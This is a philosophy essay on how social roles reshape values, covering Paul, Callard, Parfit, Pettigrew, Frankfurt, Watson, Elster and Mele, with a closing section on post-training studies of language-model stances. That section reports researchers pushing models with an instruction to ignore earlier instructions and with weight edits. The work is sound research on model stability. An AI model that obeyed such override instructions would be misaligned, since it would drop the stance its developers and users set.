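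People also seem to be no worse at predicting how transformative outcomes will feel than how familiar ones will, according to a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) that Villiger cites. People often misjudge familiar outcomes too, so this doesn't show that Tanaka would predict well. But it makes it harder to see why becoming an officer should be a special problem for rational choice.

Paul's first answer is that people should make such choices authentically, by imagining the life themselves. She thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who had always wanted children to decide against them only because surveys found parents to be less satisfied. It would be bizarre to ignore her own wishes completely, but Tanaka could consider the officers' ratings together with what she knows about herself.

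Paul's other answer is more serious. She imagines Dracula offering someone the chance to become a vampire. Their friends who have accepted all say it's wonderful, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want. In the same way, Tanaka's former colleagues rate police work by the values of police officers. A 9 from them shows how well the job suits people who love order. Tanaka still has to decide how much that should matter to someone who doesn't.

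### Learning to love something new

So far, Tanaka has treated the change as a single leap. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people often acquire new values gradually and on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), she defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation with two examples from her own life. She was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, who served meat at every meal. She decided that a good guest would not keep refusing their food, and set out to enjoy eating it. This was self-cultivation, because it served hospitality, which she already valued. Her start as a graduate student in Classics was an example of aspiration. At the time, she could only have said that she hoped for "a fulfilling life". She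 translated thousands of pages of Greek and Latin partly to find out what was good about doing so, and eventually felt a gratitude to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts that she could not have predicted from her earlier values.

Callard's main example is a student taking a music class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and compares her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her unable to appreciate music. She doesn't love music yet, so she promises herself chocolate for listening to the rest of a symphony, which a music lover would not need to do. She also can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class.

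According to Callard, Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, an idea introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). One side of the reason is something that already appeals to Jane, such as the grade or the chocolate. The other is the value of music, which she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later.

Tanaka might have a reason of this kind. She once watched a sergeant stop a fight outside a nightclub without raising her voice. Tanaka couldn't say exactly what was so good about it, but she would like to learn to do the same, and to understand what the sergeant was protecting. She could start by volunteering with the police at weekends. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) recommended easing into big decisions in this way, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Volunteering would let Tanaka learn about the job while still being able to back out. But the weekends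 might also change her a little, so by the time she decided whether to take a full-time post, she might already be judging it partly as an officer would.

A sceptic could say that Jane was after pleasure or status all along. Perhaps her friends admire people who go to concerts, and her wish to appreciate music is a derived preference, resting on a wish for admiration that she has had since school. We could test this by offering her another way to get the same benefit, such as a few clever remarks about Mahler that would impress her friends just as much. If she took them and dropped the class, the sceptic would be right. To test for pleasure, we could offer her something she already likes that is just as enjoyable as music would be.

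Callard's Jane would turn down both offers, but only because Callard has described her that way. Real students may be more like Brad than they realise. The sceptic can also say that Jane wants to be admired as a true music lover, and refuses the clever remarks for the same reason a soldier would refuse a forged medal. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's examples involve conventional values, which the aspirant can learn by imitating others. That makes status harder to rule out as a motive, since people often admire the things that others commonly aspire to love.

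Even if Jane did begin with status in mind, she could later come to love music for its own sake, as Mill thought misers come to love money. The sceptic would have to show that she'd stop listening if nobody admired her for it. (One could also say that she had a hidden love of music from the start, but that would fit any outcome.)

Katsafanas accepts that people deliberately acquire new values, but thinks ordinary desires can explain how. Katsafanas used to hate running, but liked being outdoors, having a clear head and facing a challenge, and those were reasons enough to keep going. Running then got easier and more enjoyable in new ways, and Katsafanas came to love it for itself. There were good reasons to run at each stage, though not always the same ones. Jane could likewise start out wanting chocolate and come to love Mahler without needing a special kind of reason. *Eros, Interest, and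 Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, objects that the people she describes seem to respect what they pursue intellectually without actually desiring it. Katsafanas's explanation avoids this problem because the runner wanted something from every run.

Callard and Katsafanas disagree about what reasons Jane has along the way, but their disagreement doesn't support the view that values are fixed. On either account, she can end up with a fundamental preference that she didn't have when she enrolled.

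### The nobleman's promise

Some people would rather ensure that they act on their present values even if those values later change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should "think that I cease to exist", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

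Years later, a middle-aged man asks her to let him keep his land. It is hard to say what entitles the younger man to overrule him. If they are the same person, it isn't clear why his earlier opinion should outweigh his later one. If they are different people, the younger man is giving away someone else's inheritance.

Many readers sympathise with the young man, but perhaps only because they like his ideals. Another nobleman might despise the peasants at twenty-five and make his wife promise never to let him give them anything. If he came to pity them by fifty and asked her to release him, few people would want her to refuse. If so, the peasants' need for the land probably matters much more in Parfit's case than the order in which the man held his opinions.

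### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that no single self should decide alone. He treats a person's past, present and possible future selves rather like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their utilities:

value of an option = w(past) × U(past) + w(present) × U(present) + w(future) × U(future)

The three weights add up to 1. To see how this works for Tanaka, suppose that at eighteen she dreamed of joining the police, and that if she joins now she will become one of the contented officers. Here is how each self would rate the two careers out of 10:

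| Self | Police | Youth work |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka at 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Tanaka at 30 | 4 | 7 |
| Tanaka at 45, in whichever career she chose | 9 | 6 |

The two ratings in the last row come from different possible people. The 9 is what an officer would give her life in the police, and the 6 is what a slightly tired youth worker would give hers. The best choice now depends on the weights:

| Weight on past, present and future | Police | Youth work | Choice |
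|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Youth work |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | Youth work |
| 0.2, 0.55, 0.25 | 6.05 | 5.95 | Police |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 | Police |

In the third row, Tanaka gives slightly more weight to the eighteen-year-old and slightly less to the other two, and that is enough to change her career. If she fixes the past self's weight at 0.1, she should stay in youth work when her present self's weight is above about 0.53 and join the police when it is below.

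Pettigrew thinks rationality sets few limits on the weights, but he suggests some reasonable ways to choose them. Past selves deserve weight if the present self has benefited from their sacrifices, such as saving money. Future selves should count for more if they share more memories, beliefs and values with the present one. The more the job would change Tanaka's values, the less her happiness as an officer should count. This protects her from sacrificing what she cares about now for someone she would barely recognise. Two people with identical ratings could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

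The answer also depends on whether she would be contented. If she is as likely to become an officer who rates the life at 3 as one who rates it at 9, the expected rating falls to 6. With the weights in the last row of the table, joining the police then scores only 5.4, so she should stay where she is.

The same thing would happen if officers used higher numbers, so that an officer's 9 meant no more than a youth worker's 6. In a 2022 reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Paul objects that such comparisons between selves are hard to make. Pettigrew has suggested a way to match the scales, but it's unclear whether it works. Paul also complains that Pettigrew treats our future selves as if they were other people. That seems a fair description, but treating them that way may be right for someone whose values are about to change a great deal.

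### Judging by earlier or later preferences

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve explains why it is difficult to say whether a change in preferences made someone better off. In his example, a struggling artist could become a successful banker, and would then have a banker's preferences. The artist rates possible lives from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. He gives his present life 0.8, which means he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the banker's life 0.3, mostly because he would hate to stop caring about art, but if he became the banker, he would give that life 1.

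One way to judge whether an artist would be better off becoming a banker is to rate each life by the preferences he would have while living it. If his life rates 0.8 as an artist and 1 as a banker, the change makes him better off. But this method ignores how much he now wants to go on caring about art. It implies that help remaining an artist would be worth less to him than a push towards banking.

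Another way to evaluate the change is to use the artist's present preferences throughout, so that becoming a banker takes him from 0.8 down to 0.3. Suppose he becomes a banker anyway, and a few years later he could turn back into an artist. By his old preferences this would be a great improvement, but the banker thinks it would ruin his life. It seems wrong to measure how well he is doing by values he no longer holds.

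Averaging his earlier and later values does not solve the problem. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, an average weighted by time would imply that evening classes in art appreciation are good for him, even if he now sees no value in them. Pettigrew's weights are more flexible, but any average gives less than full weight to the values of the artist, the banker or both. Voorhoeve sets aside cases of coercion or manipulation, in which the banker's approval might count for little, so the problem arises even when the change involved neither.

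Voorhoeve wants a measure of welfare that a government could use, and suggests a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise. The list would include health, leisure, time with friends and family, and whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. It might work well for deciding who needs public help, but it is less useful to Tanaka, because she could have good health and good friends in either career.

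### When to protect one's present values

An agent who judges only by its present utilities avoids these puzzles. Villiger reports that Yoaav Isaacs and others think standard decision theory requires nothing more. This view provides a simple argument for resisting changes to one's values.

Write U₀ for the agent's present utilities and U₁ for the utilities it would have after a change. If it stays the same, it will later choose whichever act has the highest expected utility by U₀. If it changes, it will choose the act that does best by U₁. No available act does better by U₀ than the first one, so

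EU₀(act chosen with U₁) ≤ EU₀(act chosen with U₀)

Judged by its present values, then, the agent gains nothing from the change and often loses. Suppose that giving the land away is worth 10 to the nobleman now, keeping it is worth 0, and there is a 40% chance that his ideals will fade. His expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6 without the document, and he is sure of 10 with it, so he should be willing to give up as much as 4 for it. He needs only to want the peasants to have the land, even if he doesn't believe that he will cease to exist or that his older self will be unhappy.

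This argument applies to fundamental preferences but not to derived ones, since an agent usually gets more of what it wants if its beliefs are accurate. An agent that never changed any of its preferences would keep even those based on mistaken beliefs. Malik, the officer who made arrests because his instructors convinced him that warnings fail, should welcome good evidence that warnings work, even though it would change which choice he prefers.

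The inequality also assumes that the change affects only which act the agent chooses, but a new role usually has other effects. In a footnote, Callard considers someone who foresees that a job will make her jaded and cynical, and who accepts it only because she thinks the good she can do there outweighs that harm. Suppose Tanaka wants above all to keep teenagers from getting hurt. As a youth worker, she protects ten a year. As an officer with her present values she would protect twenty, but the job would harden her, and after that she would protect only fourteen. By her present values, joining is still better than remaining a youth worker. She also has reason, by those values, to slow the hardening, perhaps by helping at her old youth club on Sundays.

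Some people have preferences about what they prefer, and these can favour a change. Callard had to start liking meat because she cared about hospitality. Voorhoeve describes a lover of fine food who would happily exchange that taste for a love of music, and hedonists, who would accept any new taste that gave them more pleasure. But a hedonist would still have reason to resist becoming someone who didn't care about pleasure. In these cases, people let some preferences change to satisfy others that they keep.

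The hardest case for the argument is someone who thinks her present values are incomplete. Jane currently assigns Mahler a low utility, and if she judged only by her present utilities, she should make sure the music class doesn't change her. But she enrolled because she thinks she is missing something, and she would refuse a pill that would keep her taste in music exactly as it is.

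## Revised values or revised endorsement

Novak has liked being in charge since she was six, when she told the other children on her street which games to play. Her parents thought bossiness was ugly, and she grew up ashamed of it. At twenty she joined the army, where her superiors praised her for taking charge and made her a corporal. At twenty-three she thinks her wish to command is one of the best things about her. The wish is no stronger than before, but she now approves of it.

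A role can change what a person desires, how they rank their concerns, and which of these they endorse. In Novak's case, only the endorsement changed. Ruiz, who served with her, came back from a war zone with a craving for danger and now drives too fast. He still puts his daughters' safety far above any thrill, and he wishes the craving would go away, so only his desires have changed. Haddad, a medic, has always wanted to be honest with wounded soldiers and to keep them calm, and she approves of both aims. She used to put calm first when the two conflicted and now puts honesty first, so only her ranking has changed.

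Novak wants power no more than she did before, but a researcher could easily conclude that she has become more ambitious. She now volunteers to lead patrols, which she would once have stopped herself from doing. On the Schwartz Value Survey, she might have rated authority 0 at nineteen, out of shame, and 6 at twenty-three, which would raise her score for power. It would help to know whether she always ended up leading the team in online games at sixteen, when her parents couldn't see her, because that would show that she wanted power before she joined the army.

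### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the best-known account of what it means for a person to side with one of their desires. Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own 1975 reply.

Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires, which he calls second-order desires. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, but have no wish to take the drug. More often, people want a particular desire to determine what they do, as when someone wants their desire to work to be stronger than their desire to go out. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. It is a desire for a certain desire to be one's will, which he defines as the desire that actually moves a person to act.

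Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can stop taking the drug. One hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. Another never considers which of his desires he would like to act on, and Frankfurt calls him a wanton. The third is delighted to be an addict, and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict takes the drug because a force other than his own moves him to. The willing addict takes it freely, even though he couldn't have done anything else, because he has the will he wants.

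Novak has gone from something like the unwilling addict's position to something like the willing addict's, except that she could always have resisted her desire. On Frankfurt's view, she has made the wish to command more truly her own.

The wish may have been her own even before she approved of it. Suppose that at sixteen she took over her best friend's birthday party and was ashamed of it that evening. Her friend would not accept that an outside force had done it. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) argues that people are often to blame for acting on motives they disapprove of, and quotes Watson's remark that strong desires usually seduce us rather than overpower us. Someone who gives in to temptation has partly come to see the act as worth doing. So a desire can belong to a person enough for others to hold them responsible for it, years before they approve of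 it.

### Wanting and judging worthwhile

In his 1975 reply, Watson objects that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires". Suppose Novak wants to be moved by her wish to command, but also wants to be the modest woman her parents raised. Her second-order desires now conflict, and Frankfurt's theory needs a way to determine which of them represents her. Appealing to a third-order desire might not settle this, because that desire could conflict with another of the same order.

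Frankfurt had foreseen this regress. He thought a person could end it by committing decisively to one desire, after which no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson found this unhelpful because the commitment is arbitrary if it is only a refusal to go on asking. If it is something more, then the commitment, rather than the orders of desire, explains why the desire is the person's own.

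In Watson's alternative, to value something is to judge it good, which is different from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so in any respect. A person's values, for Watson, are the aims and principles they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. People act freely when these judgements move them.

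Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order wrong. People usually ask first what is worth doing, and only then, if at all, which of their desires to act on. Novak sees a platoon milling about in the rain and judges that somebody should take charge. That judgement is why she wants to act on her desire to command.

Upbringing can produce desires without any such judgement. Watson describes someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong, and who still recoils from it despite seeing no reason to stay married. Similarly, a man who left the army ten years ago may feel guilty whenever he leaves his bed unmade, though he sees nothing wrong with it. The army gave him a lasting desire but not, in Watson's sense, a value. Guilt is therefore poor evidence that someone has internalised a standard.

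It is hard to find out what someone judges worth having, because a desire can affect their judgement while it lasts. Watson mentions people who think a thing worth having only when they want it, and regret this afterwards. If Novak approves of her wish to command only while she is giving orders, the wish may be influencing her approval. We would learn more about her judgement by asking her in the third week of her leave.

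### Later replies

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* explains, J. David Velleman applied Watson's question to Watson's own view, asking why a person's judgements should represent where they stand any more than their higher-order desires do. Novak might sincerely judge that command is worthwhile and still suspect that she is only repeating what her colonel says.

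In 1987 Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire if they want it to move them, no other higher-order desire opposes it, and they judge that further thought would not change their mind. But an addict who no longer minds his craving because he has given up hope could meet these conditions. By 1994 Frankfurt had added that the person must take an active part in shaping their will, and he called someone who does this without reservation wholehearted. Novak does not meet this added requirement if she merely got tired of feeling ashamed.

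Michael Bratman looked instead at how people plan. We make policies for ourselves, such as working after dinner, which limit what else we can plan. Some of these policies concern which of our desires should count as reasons when we decide what to do. Bratman thinks they can represent a person's own standpoint because they connect what the person does this year with what they did last year and will do next year, and such connections also help to make someone the same person over time.

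| Theory | Novak at nineteen | Novak at twenty-three |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Wants to command, but wants this desire to lose | Wants this desire to win |
| Watson | Wants to command, but judges it bad | Judges it worth doing |
| Bratman | Has a policy of ignoring the desire | Has a policy of counting it as a reason |

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman can all describe her without supposing that her desire to command grew, but they would disagree if the details were different. If she enjoys a new pride in commanding but couldn't defend it, she may meet Frankfurt's criterion but not Watson's. If she judges commanding worthwhile but never considers it when choosing a posting, she may meet Watson's criterion but not Bratman's.

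Novak's fundamental preference for being in charge is the same as it was when she was six, but it couldn't guide many of her choices while she was holding it back. If she now runs her unit, her football club and her sister's wedding, a change in endorsement has turned that old desire into a new value, so she has changed her values as well as her opinion of them.

Her endorsement may be less secure than that preference if it rests on a belief, such as that soldiers die when nobody takes charge.

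### The fox and the grapes

The army gave Novak a chance to command and taught her to approve of commanding. If a role can produce both the conduct and the approval, it is less clear what we can conclude from the approval. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) quotes Robert Kane's discussion of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Everyone there can do whatever they want, because their teachers have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are thoroughly satisfied with themselves, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth.

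People can do something similar to themselves. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from this story. A preference is adaptive, in his sense, if it has shifted to fit what the person can get, through a process that they don't notice or control. (Strictly, the fox in the fable has changed a belief about how the grapes taste. Elster was mainly interested in a fox who would stop wanting grapes.)

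Suppose Lindqvist, a newly qualified doctor, wants to be a surgeon. He would rate a surgeon's life at 9 out of 10 and a family doctor's at 6. Three hospitals turn him down for surgical training, so he becomes a family doctor. Within a year he looks down on surgeons and rates their life at 4. He no longer feels he is missing anything, but he enjoys his work no more than he expected to, because he still rates a family doctor's life at 6. Elster thought this was typical of adaptive preferences. People who deliberately set out to be content with their lot are more likely to look for what is good in it, and might raise the 6 to an 8.

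Elster contrasted adaptation with learning, and offering the lost option again can help tell them apart. If a hospital now offered Lindqvist a place and he longed for surgery again, his contempt for surgery was probably sour grapes. A doctor who had learned to hate surgery during six months in an operating theatre would turn the offer down. The test works less well after twenty years, when Lindqvist might refuse because he has forgotten too much anatomy.

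Elster used these cases against the idea that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. But not every preference that fits a person's circumstances deserves distrust. A short boy who stops dreaming of professional basketball at fifteen and takes up the cello has done something sensible, even if he never thought about it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended such preferences in 2009 and proposed using the person's own appraisal of them to tell the good ones from the bad.

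That works for the boy with the cello, but it is less reassuring when the role also shapes the appraisal. In a police force that never promotes women, an officer might decide that she never wanted to be a sergeant. She may be right to stop caring about something she can't have, and her life may go better for it. But her contentment is not evidence in favour of the rule, because the rule would produce the same contentment in sensible people whether or not it was fair.

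### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele devised a case in which someone else changes both a person's values and her approval of them. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has thought for years about how to live, and values many things above philosophy. She believes long days in the office would ruin a rich life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them.

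Beth notices that she now loves her work and finds her friends less rewarding. This surprises her, so she thinks it over using Ann's values and concludes that her new life is a good one.

Beth passes Frankfurt's test, because she wholeheartedly wants to have the desires she has. She also passes Watson's, because she judges philosophy to be the best use of her time and acts on that judgement. Bratman can object that the dean cut the connections between Beth's plans and her past, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a real difference between his theory and Frankfurt's. But after five years of twelve-hour days, Beth will have plenty of new plans that fit together, so the objection will be weaker.

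Theories are often called structural if they hold that only a person's present state of mind matters, and historical if they hold that the past matters too. Frankfurt held firmly to the structural view. He wrote that a manipulator can give someone a new character, and that person is then responsible for what they do with it, because what counts is "what we are, rather than the history of our development". In his 1971 essay, he had already allowed that if somebody deliberately turns a man into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible when the man takes the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch at the same moment may both be fully responsible for a light coming on.

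Some historical theories require a person's past to include certain things. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require people to have come to see themselves, on good evidence, as agents whom others can fairly praise or blame. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, only rules out certain pasts. He argues that people are not responsible for an action if four conditions hold: for years their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing; they were responsible for having those values; manipulators then suddenly and radically changed the values without their consent; and the change left them either unable to act otherwise, or able to only because of other values the manipulators had put there.

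Beth may not meet the first condition, since she could presumably have wanted to work a long day now and then. Mele's strongest examples are more violent. In one, a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them that morning. Many people feel she is not to blame.

Talbert disagrees about a similar case, in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. If Beth then hurts someone out of malice, Talbert argues, her victim has every reason to resent it, because blame responds to ill will and hers is real, wherever it came from. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele, suggests that such a reversal may make a person less blameworthy without removing the blame entirely.

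These arguments are mostly about responsibility, which is a separate matter from how much Beth's approval counts. Someone she insults for leaving work at five may fairly resent it, but it doesn't follow that the dean can defend himself by pointing out how happy she is. He arranged for her to approve, so she would have approved whether or not the change was good for her.

### Values that nobody chose

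A defender of Frankfurt can reply that everyone is in Beth's position. Children don't choose their first values. They get them from parents, teachers and luck, and later use them to judge everything else, including their parents.

Derk Pereboom developed this thought into an argument with four cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the first, scientists control a man's brain from moment to moment so that he commits a murder. In the second, they program him long in advance. In the third, his community indoctrinates him as a child. In the fourth, ordinary causes beyond his control lead him to the same murder. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. One could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody's approval of their own values counts for anything.

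Mele's account can avoid that conclusion because it doesn't require anyone to have created their own values. He imagines Athena, a woman who springs into existence with a full set of adult beliefs and values. Mele doesn't know whether such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for the first thing she does. As with a baby, nobody overrode her earlier values, because she had none.

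This is less true of a small child. Mele describes a kind little boy called Mickey, who is just old enough to be responsible for a few of his actions. Manipulators give him a nasty child's values overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Michael McKenna thinks that a child this young has his starting values only by luck, so how Mickey got his doesn't matter. Mele thinks blaming Mickey would be unfair, because he had already adjusted his behaviour a little in response to its consequences, and so had some part in shaping the values that the manipulators replaced.

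Mele seems right about this, and the point applies even more clearly to adults. The problem in Beth's case is that the dean overrode years of her own thinking. Her parents may have influenced her just as deeply, but they had much less to override.

A person's history can also matter because it can leave them unable to see that their values are wrong. Talbert recounts Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father, a vicious dictator, raised him to admire cruelty. JoJo approves of the man he has become. Wolf thinks he is not responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing has left him unable to recognise that it is wrong. If a soldier's training did the same to him, his approval of the man he had become would count for as little as JoJo's.

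Role training rarely resembles what happened to Beth, because it takes months and the trainees have usually agreed to it. McKenna compares a man who freely gets drunk and then drives with one whose captors force tequila into him and put him behind the wheel. The two may be equally drunk when they crash, but only the first is responsible. A volunteer who knew that the army would harden him is more like the first man, and a conscript is more like the second. But few volunteers foresee everything the army will do to them. Mele's conditions also cover only sudden changes, so they could miss a slow indoctrination.

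### Four tests of an acceptable change

The distinction between replacement, development and refinement of values comes from *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), part of a series of essays on how values change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper from the same year, argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, depending on how the change came about rather than whether the new values are good. One person who finds jazz dull may suspect they are missing something and listen for weeks until they love it. Another may love it because a cult that venerates jazz used drugs and psychological pressure on them. Both end up with the same taste, but the first person directed the change and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. Someone who came to love jazz because a website kept recommending jazz videos is somewhere in between.

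Asking how far a person directed a change is a useful start, but the question is too vague to settle the case of a recruit who freely chose a training that then left him few choices. It helps to ask four narrower questions: whether the person knew what was happening to them, whether they could resist or leave, whether the change responded to good reasons, and whether they would approve of it both before and after it happened.

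Basic training does fairly well on awareness, since every recruit knows that the army intends to change them. It does less well on the freedom to leave, because in many armies a volunteer can go home in the first weeks but commits a crime by doing so in the second year. One can defend this as a promise to oneself, like that of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the sirens safely, though Ulysses knew what he would want to do when he heard them and was bound for hours rather than years.

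A medical student can leave at any time, though they would lose several years and perhaps be left with a large debt. Students can also ask why a treatment works and expect an answer, whereas a recruit who asks why he must fold his socks a certain way probably won't be given a reason. So medical school seems more acceptable than military training. But both change people in several ways at once, and the tests give different results for different changes. The soldier in the table is a volunteer, and his contempt for civilians is an invented example.

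| Change | Did they know? | Could they leave? | Did it respond to reasons? | Approval before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier: prompt obedience | Yes | Only early on | Partly | Usually both |
| Soldier: contempt for civilians | No | Only early on | Hardly | Perhaps only after |
| Medical student: precision | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Yes | Both |
| Medical student: impatience with chronic pain | No | Yes, at a cost | Partly | Perhaps neither |

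Some medical students apparently come to care less about patients with bad backs, though few applicants expect to. Because nobody announces this change, students have little chance to resist it. The army is harsher, but it is open about wanting obedience.

No change should have to pass all four tests. The racist who gave up his racism after getting to know his neighbour might have been horrified to learn in advance that he would, and he may not have noticed it happening. His earlier disapproval shouldn't count for much, because it rested on false beliefs about people like his neighbour. Beth's case shows that approval afterwards is too easy to get.

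Responsiveness to reasons seems the most important of the four, but it can describe either a person's values or the process that produced them. Beth's new values respond to reasons as well as Ann's do, since by design she would reach whatever conclusions Ann would. The process that gave Beth those values did not respond to reasons, because it would have worked equally well if philosophy were a waste of time. A recruit might also come to value obedience because his instructor shows him why soldiers who hesitate get their friends killed, but he would not have done so if the instructor's evidence had been bad and he had noticed.

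One could also tell people how they came to approve of their values and see whether they still do. Suppose Novak learns that the army was short of corporals that year and told its officers to praise anyone who took charge. She might feel foolish, or she might decide that she deserved the praise anyway. If she still approved of her values, her approval would carry more weight than before. But Beth might thank the dean if she learned what he had done, because he erased the values she could have used to object. Novak still knows exactly what her parents would say and can ask herself whether they had a point.

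## Artificial agents whose values come from training

In Mele's story, the dean had to hire psychologists and brainwashers to replace Beth's values. AI companies routinely change how their systems answer moral and political questions, sometimes without meaning to. Researchers can also make exact copies of one system and train each copy differently, which nobody can do with police recruits.

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further in a stage called post-training. Post-training usually begins with imitation, in which an algorithm takes examples of questions with good answers and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely. Next, people or other programs compare or score different answers, and the algorithm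 makes the preferred ones more likely. One family of methods for doing this is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the algorithm makes those that earn a high score, or "reward", more likely.

For these systems, "value" has to mean only a stable pattern of stances or choices, which is less than it means for people. A model that reliably argues for more immigration has a value in this sense. The experiments do not show that any model cares about immigration or anything else.

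### When a model's stances form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, questioned models repeatedly during post-training to find out when stances appear. They used 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of eleven topics. In each round, a model answered every question five times, and another model estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A model's value on immigration is the average probability of each of these three stances, and the three averages add up to 1.

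The researchers started with four models that had only learned to predict text, and trained them to imitate one of two popular collections of answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a machine. When a small Llama 3 model imitated WildChat, its average for neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. When an identical copy imitated Alpaca, that average changed by only 0.01, but its average for support rose by 0.15.

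The two collections differ in the same way. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat are neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. Their makers mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up stances nobody intended to teach. Some of the early shift may instead come from the models learning to answer questions at all, since they had previously been trained only to predict text. The study leaves out any stances the models acquired during that earlier training.

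Bhatia and colleagues conclude that imitation sets a model's values and that later training towards preferred answers rarely changes them. This conclusion fits their results for abortion and immigration better than those for climate change, where two of the three methods they tried raised support by 0.20 and 0.27. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

The researchers give a good reason why the later stage of training often changes so little. In the usual collections of preferred and rejected answers, each pair mostly differs in style, such as length or tone, and takes much the same stance. So they built their own collection of 9,453 questions, each with one answer in favour and one against. When they marked the answers in favour as better, a method called DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, while another method, PPO, did not change it.

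PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β sets the cost of changing them. Suppose a model supports a proposal in 80% of its answers and opposes it in 20%, and that opposing it now earns one point while supporting it earns nothing. The best the model can do is to multiply each old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If β is 1, opposition rises to only 40%. If β is 4, it rises to 24%, and if β is 0.25, to 93%. A model can therefore keep an old stance because its developers made change expensive, which tells us nothing about how attached to the stance it is.

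### The same answers after different histories

Two models can give the same answers now but differ in how easily those answers change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with American survey questions that divide two groups, including 200 on which most Democrats chose one answer and most Republicans another. They made eleven training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and used them in different stages of post-training.

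The models exaggerated the mixture of answers they were trained on. For example, if 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the model gave the Democratic answer to more than 70% of the questions covered in training. This happened less when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, on questions not covered in training, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

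Liu and colleagues then tried to push the models towards the other party's answers. Some methods work while the model is in use, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Others alter the weights, either by shrinking the change that the last stage of training had made or by training the model further on the other party's answers. The table shows how often one Llama model switched sides on questions where it had agreed with Democrats. All three rows describe models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training.

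| Preference after the first stage | Instruction to switch | Last stage's change shrunk | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that began as Republican almost never obeyed the instruction, yet they switched most often when the researchers shrank the last change to the weights. That makes sense, because shrinking it takes a model partway back to its Republican stage. If we judged these models as we might judge a police officer, by whether they behave the same way under a new sergeant, their values would seem the most settled of the three, but the results of changing their weights suggest the opposite. The pattern was similar in models with a third stage of training, but these figures come from a single model and cover only questions about party.

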